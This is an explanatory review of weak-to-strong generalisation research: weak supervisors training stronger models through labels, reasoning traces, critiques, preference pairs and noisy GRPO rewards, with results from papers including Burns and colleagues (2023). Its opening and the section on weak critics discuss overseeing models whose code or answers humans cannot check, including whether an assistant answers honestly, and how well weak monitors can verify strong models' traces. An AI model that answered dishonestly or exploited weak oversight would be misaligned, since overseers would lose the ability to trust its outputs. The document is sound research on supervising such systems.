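# Weak-to-strong generalisation: supervising reasoning, learning from weak preference pairs, and eliciting capabilities without labels

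## The problem of training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the experimental finding that a capable language model trained on a less capable model's answers often becomes better at the task than the model that supplied them. The term also refers to the resulting research problem of how to make this happen reliably and how far it can go. The less capable party, whether a person or a model, is called the weak supervisor, and the model in training is called the strong student.

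The problem is of practical interest because developers now shape models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works well as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer could still give a rating, and training would still use it, but the rating would reflect only what looked right to the reviewer.

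Some work avoids this difficulty because a machine can check it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for any referee to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate proof checkers had accepted the exported proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own machine checks finished without errors.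 His attempt at a human-readable guide had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

People can be sure of a result long before they understand it if a checker exists. But according to the Lean reference manual, a check is meaningful only if one believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had vetted the statement beforehand. Nobody has a complete formal statement of "this code is safe to run" or "this answer is honest" to give to a checker, so the supervisor has to rely on their own judgement.

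### What a supervisor supplies in ordinary training

Language models begin as base models, which developers train only to predict text. A base model may have the knowledge to answer a question and still not answer it, because a lot of the text that follows questions on the internet doesn't answer them.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further on inputs paired with the outputs they want, which it learns to imitate. The supervisor has to produce each output, whether it is a long written answer or a single label such as "true", and the model gets no signal that distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones.

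Preference learning requires less from the supervisor, who only has to mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then makes the model favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. RLHF usually does this by training a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then using reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, directly adjusts the model's probabilities without a separate reward model.

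In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own solutions and earns a reward when a checker finds the final answer correct. Nobody has to write or compare solutions, but someone must still supply the answer key or the test, so the method works only on problems that have a checker. A checker that looks only at the final answer will also reward a correct answer reached through bad reasoning.

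A weak supervisor is poorly equipped to teach a student a skill that neither of them has. If the student already learned the skill in pretraining, the supervisor only has to get the student to use it, which is called elicitation. Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervision can work this way. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should have some internal grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions. Flawed labels might then be enough to indicate which of the many things the model represents is the one the supervisor wants.

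### The experiment of 2023

The test that matters would have people supervise a model far more capable than they are and score the result against a reliable answer key, but nobody can run it yet. Burns and colleagues instead use a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their procedure for a task with known answers is as follows.

1. Split the training data in half and fine-tune a small base model on the true labels of the first half. Its accuracy on separate test questions is the weak performance.
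2. Let the small model label the second half. On yes-or-no tasks its labels are probabilities, and some of them point the wrong way.
3. Fine-tune a large base model on those labels, without showing it the true ones. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

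PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student matched its supervisor, 1 if it reached the ceiling, and negative if it scored below its supervisor.

PGR measures the transfer, and it can rank two students differently than accuracy does. A side experiment in the same paper shows this. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled pictures for two newer vision models, both pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels.

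| Student model | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The second student is more accurate but has a lower PGR because it had a larger gap to recover. The PGR is also sensitive to noise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If they are two points apart, a one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

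The vision experiment also provides some evidence for elicitation. Neither student had seen a classification label in pretraining, so the supervisor was drawing out knowledge that the students had never had a chance to show. However, this evidence comes from one task, using a simple classifier on top of frozen features.

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The supervisors were small models from this family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. Accounts of the paper often say that GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, but "GPT-2-level" describes the supervisors' ability. Researchers still use this set-up, which *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes as a "workhorse" for studying imperfect supervision, and PGR remains a standard measure in new work.

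### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The language tasks were 22 public data sets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels did well on these tasks. Even with very weak supervisors and much larger students, the PGR was above 0.2, and for the largest students it was often above 0.5. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and the rise with student size is encouraging if students keep growing.

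Results were worse on chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best first move. The PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. The paper's appendix also compares the students with the base models, which had seen chess games in pretraining and could attempt the puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model before fine-tuning, so their PGR was positive even though fine-tuning had made them worse at the puzzles.

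Burns and colleagues tried supervising in smaller steps. The smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised the next, with two intermediate models before the largest student. This bootstrapping raised the PGR on chess, especially for the large students, but it helped little on language tasks in early trials and not at all on reward modelling. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a similar chain with an added filter, a small network that predicts from the teacher's internal states which of its labels are correct, so that each student learns only from those.

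The third setting was reward modelling, using comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each comparison consisted of a conversation, two candidate replies, and a label for the reply a person preferred. The student had to predict the label. It usually recovered about a tenth of the gap, and the PGR almost never passed 0.2, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute.

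This result bore most directly on practice. In RLHF, the assistant learns human judgement through the reward model, so everything it learns in the reinforcement step depends on that model. If a strong model trained on weak preferences makes a reward model only slightly better than its supervisor, RLHF will optimise the assistant towards roughly the supervisor's standard, even if the assistant is capable of more. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work will probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability. They did not test this directly, because they measured the reward model's accuracy but did not run the reinforcement step. That step could make the assistant worse, because optimisation tends to lead it to replies that the reward model overrates.

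Training the student first to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, without the preferences, raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that moment required the true labels, which a real weak supervisor would not have. The paper left open why reward modelling lagged so far behind the language tasks.

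### Imitation, and a loss that permits disagreement

It is surprising that a student can outperform its supervisor, because the training objective rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. With unlimited data, a perfect fit to those labels would give a PGR of exactly zero. The gains depend on the student departing from the labels where they are wrong.

Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall well before the first pass through the data was complete. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the limits of generalisation to the quality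 of the weak model and to excessive training on its labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large distillation experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes matters as much as the number. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they built the supervisor so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student hardly improved on it. In the most extreme version, they put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, as a remark like "I think this is correct", so the student only had to copy it. The average PGR dropped to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. This is a problem for the analogy with human supervisors, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, because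 future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say.

Their best remedy on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for trusting its own prediction. It amounts to changing the target that the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own hardened prediction

The hardened prediction is the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold, and α is its weight in the training target. If the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.6, which is above the threshold, plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student moves up, further from its supervisor. Training starts with α at zero and raises it over the first fifth of the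 run, so the student initially learns what the task is from the weak labels.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as intended. But the loss contains no information about the truth, so it reinforces whatever answer the student already favours, right or wrong. When the gap between the models was small, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. A student could also satisfy the extra term by giving every question the same answer. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch fell above it. This suits balanced yes-or-no questions but has no obvious counterpart for an essay or a long proof.

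Experiments with linear probes also support the view that weak labels elicit more than they teach. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without altering the model. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on the untouched base model, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on true labels, the probe reached 78%. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations. The probe still needed true labels, so this is evidence about what the model represents, not yet a way to supervise it.

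### Changing what the supervisor supplies

In all these experiments, the supervisor supplies one label per question or one verdict per pair of replies, and the student chooses or rates. Even the chess student gives only a single move. Much of what people now want from models is longer, such as a derivation, a program or a piece of research. Three later lines of work keep the weak supervisor but change what it contributes.

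In one line of research, the weak model supplies reasoning. It writes out its intermediate steps (a reasoning trace), criticises the strong model's attempts, or provides the rewards for reinforcement learning. Unlike a wrong label, a trace with a wrong final answer may still contain a useful method.

In another line of work, the weak supervisor supplies comparisons. The student trains on pairs of answers that may both be worse than what it could write itself, in the hope that the difference between them indicates a direction in which it can improve. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the better answer of such a pair would pull the student down to that answer's level.

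The last line of research uses no input from the supervisor, and its starting point is already in the 2023 paper. Burns and colleagues list properties that the right generalisation should have and that a researcher may be able to measure without knowing the true answers. The student should disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, which the confidence loss is meant to encourage. The concept it has learned should be salient, meaning prominent enough in the model that eliciting it takes little change. Its answers should also be logically consistent with one another and stay the same when a question is rephrased. Salience and consistency depend only on the student, so a researcher who can measure them can search for the labelling that satisfies them best, and the weak labels may then add little.

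## Learning to reason from a weaker model's solutions and criticism

A reasoning trace, unlike a yes-or-no label, can be partly right. A trace may run to a thousand tokens (word fragments), and supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce all of them. If the weak teacher makes an arithmetic error in one line, the student trains on that error just as it does on the correct steps around it. But discarding every trace that contains an error would also discard usable methods.

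Leaving out the weak model's reasoning steps doesn't help. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a strong model on a weak model's bare answers to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The student scored 13.6%, below its teacher's 14.6%. When they included the weak model's written steps, the student scored 75.2%, only 0.4 points above its teacher's 74.8%.

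### One problem under three kinds of supervision

Suppose a café serves two soups and two mains, and a meal of one soup and one main costs £13. What would it cost to order every possible meal once? There are 2 × 2 = 4 meals, so the answer is 4 × 13 = £52. A weak model tries the problem twice:

- Trace A: 2 × 2 = 4 meals, and 4 × 13 = £42.
- Trace B: 2 + 2 = 4 meals, and 4 × 13 = £52.

With plain imitation, the student trains on both traces. The slip in trace A may do little harm, because the student can already multiply 4 by 13 and the weak model won't make the same slip every time. Adding instead of multiplying is a more consistent mistake, so it is easier for the student to learn.

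A filter on the final answer keeps trace B and discards trace A. A student that learned trace B's method would count seven possible meals on a menu with three soups and four mains, when there are twelve. The filter also requires someone to know that the answer is £52.

When the weak model provides a critique, the student attempts the problem first. Suppose the student pairs each soup with only one main, finds two meals and answers £26. The weak model comments, "Check whether you have counted every combination." Even if the weak model can't solve the problem, the student can recount and reach £52. A bad comment, such as that each dish may appear only once, would reinforce the error. Anyone training on critiques therefore has to decide which ones helped, most easily by checking whether the revised answer is £52.

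### Imitating weak solutions

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, one of the first attempts, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) fine-tuned the strong model on a selected subset of the weak model's solutions, then used preference learning so that the strong model could also learn from the weak model's mistakes. *Allspark* (2026), a paper on weak-to-strong transfer, treats this work as the extension of the 2023 method from labels to reasoning.

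Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, objected that the method still depended on a curated data set, and tried imitation without the selection. Their students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the teachers had between 0.5 and 14 billion. Each teacher wrote one solution to each of the harder training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. The students learned to imitate either all of a teacher's solutions or only those with a correct final answer.

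The paper's headline is that weak supervision recovers about 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. This figure comes from one pairing on one benchmark: the 7-billion student, the 1.5-billion teacher, correct traces only, and test problems from MATH. The yardstick is the same student trained with RLVR, which scored 80.2%. The measure is the PGR with that score as the ceiling:

(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 0.94

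The calculation uses the teacher's score of 59.0% as the baseline, although the student scored 60.2% before any training. The choice of baseline hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal with a weaker teacher. One can see this by also calculating how much of its own possible gain, from 60.2% to 80.2%, the 7-billion-parameter student achieved.

| Teacher (its own score) | Traces used | Student after training | Share of gap, from teacher's score | Share of gap, from student's starting score |
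|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion (32.2%) | all | 52.0% | 41% | −41% |
| 0.5 billion (32.2%) | correct only | 69.2% | 77% | 45% |
| 1.5 billion (59.0%) | all | 71.2% | 58% | 55% |
| 1.5 billion (59.0%) | correct only | 79.0% | 94% | 94% |

Training on all of the smallest teacher's traces made the student worse, yet by the standard measure the student still recovered 41% of the gap. The result with the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher is more impressive, because that teacher was slightly less accurate than the student and even its unfiltered traces raised the student's score by 11 points.

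Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's ability to reason matters more than its size. They compared teachers trained with RLVR, which they call reasoners, with base models. Traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner brought the 7-billion-parameter student to 71.2% on MATH, while traces from a 32-billion-parameter base model brought it to 67.2%, although the base model scored higher than the reasoner on AMC, a 40-question competition test (42.5% versus 27.5%).

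So size alone does not make a good teacher. But the small teacher had been trained on MATH problems with an answer key and the large one had not, so "ability to reason" here includes the effect of that training. Among the reasoning teachers, size also helped up to a point. For the 32-billion-parameter student, moving from a 1.5-billion to a 7-billion teacher improved the MATH result by 11.4%, and moving from there to a 32-billion teacher added 0.4%.

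The students also improved when trained only on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The 7B student reached 70.2%, almost as high as with all of the same teacher's traces. The 32B student with the 14B teacher scored nearly the same with wrong traces (83.2%), all traces (83.6%) and correct traces (83.8%). Part of what the students learned may simply be to write out a full solution. On the AMC problems, the 7B student's average response grew from about 880 tokens to about 1,550 after training on unfiltered traces.

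Yuan and colleagues print one case in full, a real counterpart to the café problem. The task is to count the sequences of one to ten subsets of {1, …, 10} in which each set contains the one before it, and to give the last digit of the total. Each of the ten elements can first appear in any of the n sets in a sequence or in none, so there are (n + 1)^10 sequences of length n. The weak teacher found this formula but took the last digit of 5^10 to be 0 instead of 5, and gave the wrong answer. The student trained on weak traces correctly answered 5. Yuan and colleagues say that it kept the teacher's structure and corrected the calculation.

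The student used the wrong formula, n^10, but still got the right last digit because the correct and incorrect totals over lengths one to ten differ by 11^10 − 1, which ends in 0. A filter on final answers would keep the student's solution and throw away the teacher's, which was much closer to correct.

### Filtering without an answer key

A supervisor who does not know the answers can still estimate which reasoning traces to trust. Shi and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each question from the weak model and took the most common final answer. They used the share of solutions that reached this answer as the model's confidence, and kept only the questions where it exceeded a chosen threshold. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct to supervise Llama 3 70B, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to supervise a 67-billion-parameter one. The models' scores on 500 MATH problems were as follows.

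| | Llama 3 student | DeepSeek student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| No filter | 27.2% | 16.8% |
| Threshold 30% | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| Threshold 50% | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| Threshold 70% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| Threshold 90% | 32.6% | 12.0% |
| Threshold 100% | 22.6% | not reported |
| Trained on correct solutions | 33.2% | 19.6% |

The labels became more accurate as the threshold rose, but the students improved only up to a point. When Shi and colleagues kept only the questions on which all ten samples agreed, the Llama student did worse than its teacher. They argue that the weak model gives consistent answers mainly to easy questions, so a strict filter removes the hard ones. On MATH's five-level scale, the average difficulty of the training questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The filter also left fewer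 examples, which may explain part of the student's decline.

To remedy this, Shi and colleagues bring back the hard questions that the filter discarded. The student trained on the filtered set answers them, the same kind of agreement filter selects among its answers, and the original strong model trains again on both sets. This took the Llama student to 35.2% at best, higher than the score from training on correct solutions. (The "ceiling" in these experiments is the result of one training run, and a student can exceed it.) The improvement over the first round amounts to four test problems, and the second round did not always help. After a first filter at 60%, four of the six settings they tried left the student below the 31.4% it already had.

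Choosing the threshold is the harder practical problem. The best value was 70% for Llama and 30% for DeepSeek, and using 70% for DeepSeek would have given slightly worse results than no filter. Shi and colleagues compared thresholds by their test scores and describe no separate validation set, so choosing the threshold required correct answers even though applying the filter does not.

### Failed attempts

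In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to use the weak model's failures instead of filtering them out. They worked with agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. The tasks were shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (AlfWorld).

Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, attempted each task several times, and the environment scored every attempt. The attempts were then merged into a tree, where attempts that begin with the same actions share a path until their actions first differ. If one branch leads to success and the other to failure, the mistake probably happened where they split.

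The strong student, Llama 2 13B, learned from this tree in one of two ways. The first used DPO to train it to favour the better branch at each fork. The second used a search procedure to look for the path with the best average score, which the student then imitated. On WebShop, the weak model earned an average reward of 47.1, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the expert demonstrations earned 51.0. The student reached 53.2 with DPO and 56.9 with the search. The four results ranked in the same order in the other two environments.

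Pairing good and bad attempts at forks seems to help more than pairing them at random. On AlfWorld, with Llama 3 8B as the student, the baseline scored 59.7, random pairing scored 60.4, and pairing at forks scored 61.9. The search version scored 65.7. Its student imitates only the selected path, and the search uses failures only to avoid bad branches. Most of the gain therefore came from finding a good path among many weak attempts, and less came from showing the student failed attempts.

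### Weak models as critics

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model doesn't have to supply a solution, and its comment can be as general as a reminder to check a boundary case.

Without any training, criticism from a weaker model helped most on IFEval, a test of whether responses obey checkable instructions. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, improved from 61.6% to 72.1% with comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the same pair improved only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B improved by two problems, from 71.7% to 75.0%, with a critic that could solve 40% of the problems itself.

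Jin and colleagues also report larger gains when the model gets sixteen attempts at each question and only one has to be correct. On GPQA, this score rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. But GPQA is multiple-choice, so anything that makes a model vary its answers increases the chance that one of the sixteen is right.

It is also unclear how much the criticism contributes, because Jin and colleagues ran no control in which the strong model revised its answer without a critic. Another comparison suggests that a second try accounts for much of the gain. They took critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused them on the model's other first answers. On IFEval, with sixteen attempts, the model succeeded on 77.8% of prompts without revision, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with the harmful ones.

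To make the improvement permanent, the researchers trained the strong model to answer as if it had already read the critique. The model answers each question several times, the critic critiques the answers, and the model revises them. A critique is used for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. One copy of the model then sees the critique, and a second copy that does not see it learns to match the first copy's next-token probabilities. The model writes new answers after every round, so the critic always responds to the model's current mistakes.

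On IFEval, training raised the average score from 61.6% to 68.7%, and the gain lasted until the end of training. The gain on science questions was less stable. A 4-billion-parameter student with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic improved from 38.2% to 42.7% in the best of ten passes through the data, but finished at 39.3%. The test had only 121 questions, and identifying the best pass requires knowing their correct answers.

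### Weak models as probes

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Woodpecker Distillation*, use even less of the weak model's output, inserting a patch of at most sixteen tokens from it into the strong model's unfinished solution. The strong model continues from there, and an answer checker determines whether the patch helped. The weak model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, was about the same size as the strong one, Qwen3-4B, but much worse at mathematics, averaging 36.8% over five benchmarks compared with 53.4%.

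Wang and colleagues say that imitating the patches, or the solutions that follow them, works less well than the patches themselves, though they give no figures for this. Their method instead compares how successful and unsuccessful patches change the strong model's predictions about what comes next. The training target for a token v is

q(v) ∝ p₀(v) × (p₊(v) / p₋(v))^η

Here p₀ is the model's original probability for the token, p₊ is its average probability after helpful patches, p₋ is its average after unhelpful ones, and η is the strength of the correction, set to 2. A cap on the ratio keeps any token's probability from moving too far. If a token has a probability of 0.4 after helpful patches and 0.2 after unhelpful ones, the ratio is 2 and the token's weight is four times its original probability, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The student sees only its own unpatched solution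 during training, so it needs no patches afterwards.

The average score rose from 53.4% to 54.8%. When the strong model wrote its own patches, the score stayed at 53.4%, which is the best evidence that using a different, weaker model helps. Without the unhelpful patches, the score fell to 22.1%. A fall that large suggests that the comparison with them is needed mainly to cancel out the effects that any inserted text has on the model, helpful or not.

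### Labels for single steps

Another option is to use a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace separately as the solution unfolds. Training one normally requires experts to label steps. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the experts on biology questions, such as whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another.

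Chan and colleagues collected several automatic labels for every step. A 32-billion-parameter model judged the step under three different prompts. Smaller models continued the reasoning from that point, and the step counted as good if at least half of their continuations reached the true answer. A majority vote decided the final label. The researchers then estimated each label's reliability from whether the labellers agreed on that step and on the twenty most similar steps. They chose training examples with a balanced mix of reliable and doubtful labels.

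In a test, the reward model chose the best of eight candidate solutions on a type of cell that it had not seen in training. Training it on 100,000 selected examples, less than a third of the full set of 351,000, gave an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for the full set. Taking a majority vote among candidate answers gave 55.6.

"Weak" here means noisy, since the judge was eight times the size of the 4-billion-parameter student. The main results are based on final answers, so they don't directly show that the reward model recognises good steps. On a question with two possible answers, a continuation that guesses is right half the time, which is the threshold for a good step.

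### Where correct answers come in

Nearly all of these experiments use correct answers somewhere, which a real weak supervisor would often lack.

| Method | What the weak source supplies | Where correct answers enter |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, all traces | Full solutions | RLVR training of the teachers |
| Yuan and colleagues, correct traces | Full solutions | RLVR training of the teachers, and the filter |
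| Shi and colleagues | Solutions that reach a common answer | Comparison of thresholds on test scores |
| Ye and colleagues | Sequences of actions | Expert demonstrations and the environment's scores |
| Jin and colleagues, revision only | Comments | Nowhere in the procedure |
| Jin and colleagues, training | Comments | Filter on the revised answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Short patches | Sorting of patches by an answer checker |
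| Chan and colleagues | Step labels | Both kinds of automatic labeller |

A developer who has an answer key could use it to train the strong model directly, so a fair test compares training with the weak model's help against training with the key alone. Yuan and colleagues found that imitating correct weak traces did about as well as RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter student, in a 25th of the training time. Wang and colleagues' method scored one point higher than fine-tuning the strong model on its own correct solutions, which reached 53.8% with the same problems, checker and sampling budget. On WebShop, the strong model scored 52.0 when trained on pairs of its own attempts and 53.2 when trained on pairs from the weak model's tree. So even when an answer key is available, a weak model can greatly reduce training time and slightly improve accuracy. The next section covers training with rewards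 that are often wrong.

### Whether a weak critic can follow a strong model

Criticism seems to be the form of weak supervision most likely to work without an answer key, because the strong model solves the problem. But the critic has to understand the strong model's reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 84,000 traces from twelve reasoning models. They gave weaker models incomplete traces and measured how well those models could finish the task, which they call transfer utility. Traces from the best-performing models and from the most efficient models ranked lowest.

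This means that the traces that most need outside checking tend to be the hardest for a weaker model to use, which is a problem for weak critics. Finishing a solution is more demanding than noticing that it omits a case, but Roytburg and colleagues also found that transfer utility predicts how well weak monitors can verify traces in mathematics and logic, where many steps build on one another. The link was weaker for traces that rely mostly on facts.

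A critic that cannot follow the strong model's trace can still prompt it to check its work, and the results on IFEval suggest that even this may help. But the strong model could prompt itself to do that. Jin and colleagues tested critics from the same family as the strong model and roughly a quarter of its size, so their results leave open whether a critic can still give specific feedback when the size gap is much wider.

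## Reinforcement learning when rewards are scarce or wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs an answer key, but a weak supervisor may have very few answers, many wrong ones, or none. If it has none, the reward has to come from the model's own outputs.

### How rewards become a training signal

Most of the experiments below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model samples a group of solutions to each problem, and a checker gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then converts each reward r into an advantage:

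advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Take the café problem again, where the correct answer is £52. Suppose the model samples eight solutions, of which five reach £52, two reach £26 and one reaches £42. With the right answer key, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the five correct solutions get an advantage of +0.77 each and the other three get −1.29. (Dividing by seven instead of eight in the standard deviation would give +0.72 and −1.21. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

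Suppose the supervisor wrongly enters £26 in the key. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The two solutions that reached £26 get +1.73 each, and the other six, including all five correct ones, get −0.58 each.

If a share p of the group earns the reward, each rewarded solution gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so training reinforces a rewarded answer more strongly when it is rare. If every solution earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the problem has no effect on training. A wrong label therefore does damage only when it matches a mistake that the model already makes.

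### Learning from eight problems

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested GRPO with few labels, wrong labels and no labels. They used general Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion, which had trained on about a trillion more tokens of mathematics, and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. The problems covered mathematics, science and computer-generated graph puzzles. (The main text of the paper prints the group's maximum reward where the formula needs the mean. This must be a slip, because no solution could then have a positive advantage, and the appendix uses the mean.)

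For every model, the researchers sampled 16 solutions to each candidate problem and kept only the problems that the model solved at least once but not every time. This filter removes problems on which all the rewards would probably be equal, but it requires an answer key. All three settings used the filtered problems, so even the runs without labels relied on correct answers for problem selection.

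The training sets ranged from 8 to 2,048 problems. To compare runs, Rahman and colleagues recorded when the reward saturated, meaning the first update at which the average training reward reached 99% of its highest value in that run. The table gives results for training on eight problems, with the gain on MATH-500 (500 test problems from MATH) up to saturation.

| Subject of the eight problems | Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 |
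|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Mathematics | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 points |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 points |
| Science | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 points |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 21.0 points |
| Graph puzzles | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 9.1 points |

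Rahman and colleagues conclude that a long rise in training reward suggests learning, while a short one suggests memorisation. When trained on eight problems, Llama quickly earned nearly perfect rewards but improved much less on new problems. It needed at least 512 training problems for a meaningful gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did about as well with eight maths problems as with 2,048 at the same point in training. Its MATH-500 score rose by at most another 1.5 points after the reward saturated.

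Slow saturation is clearly linked to large gains when the two families are compared, but the link is weaker within Qwen. The general 1.5-billion-parameter model saturated much sooner than the mathematical one and still gained more on MATH-500. Its MATH-500 gain is even larger in the appendix, at 42.6 points. It gained less on AMC, the competition test, and on a set of hard science questions.

The subject of the eight problems also mattered surprisingly little. Eight graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score by 21 points. The model can't have learned algebra from these puzzles, so most of the gain must be elicitation, which may include simply learning to present answers in a form the checker accepts.

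Llama may also have had less left to elicit, because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, while the Qwen models were base models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used their own prompts to test the same two small models before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.0% on MATH-500 and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct scored 36.8%.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

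Rahman and colleagues corrupted a label by sampling 96 solutions from the model and replacing the correct answer with the most common wrong one. This is the harmful case in the café example, since the new label matches a mistake the model often makes. In the main experiments, they used 2,048 problems and corrupted up to 90% of the labels.

With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, most models scored about as well as they did with uncorrupted labels. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70% corruption. Llama got worse in those two subjects from 50% onwards, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost identically at every level of corruption, so it fitted the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

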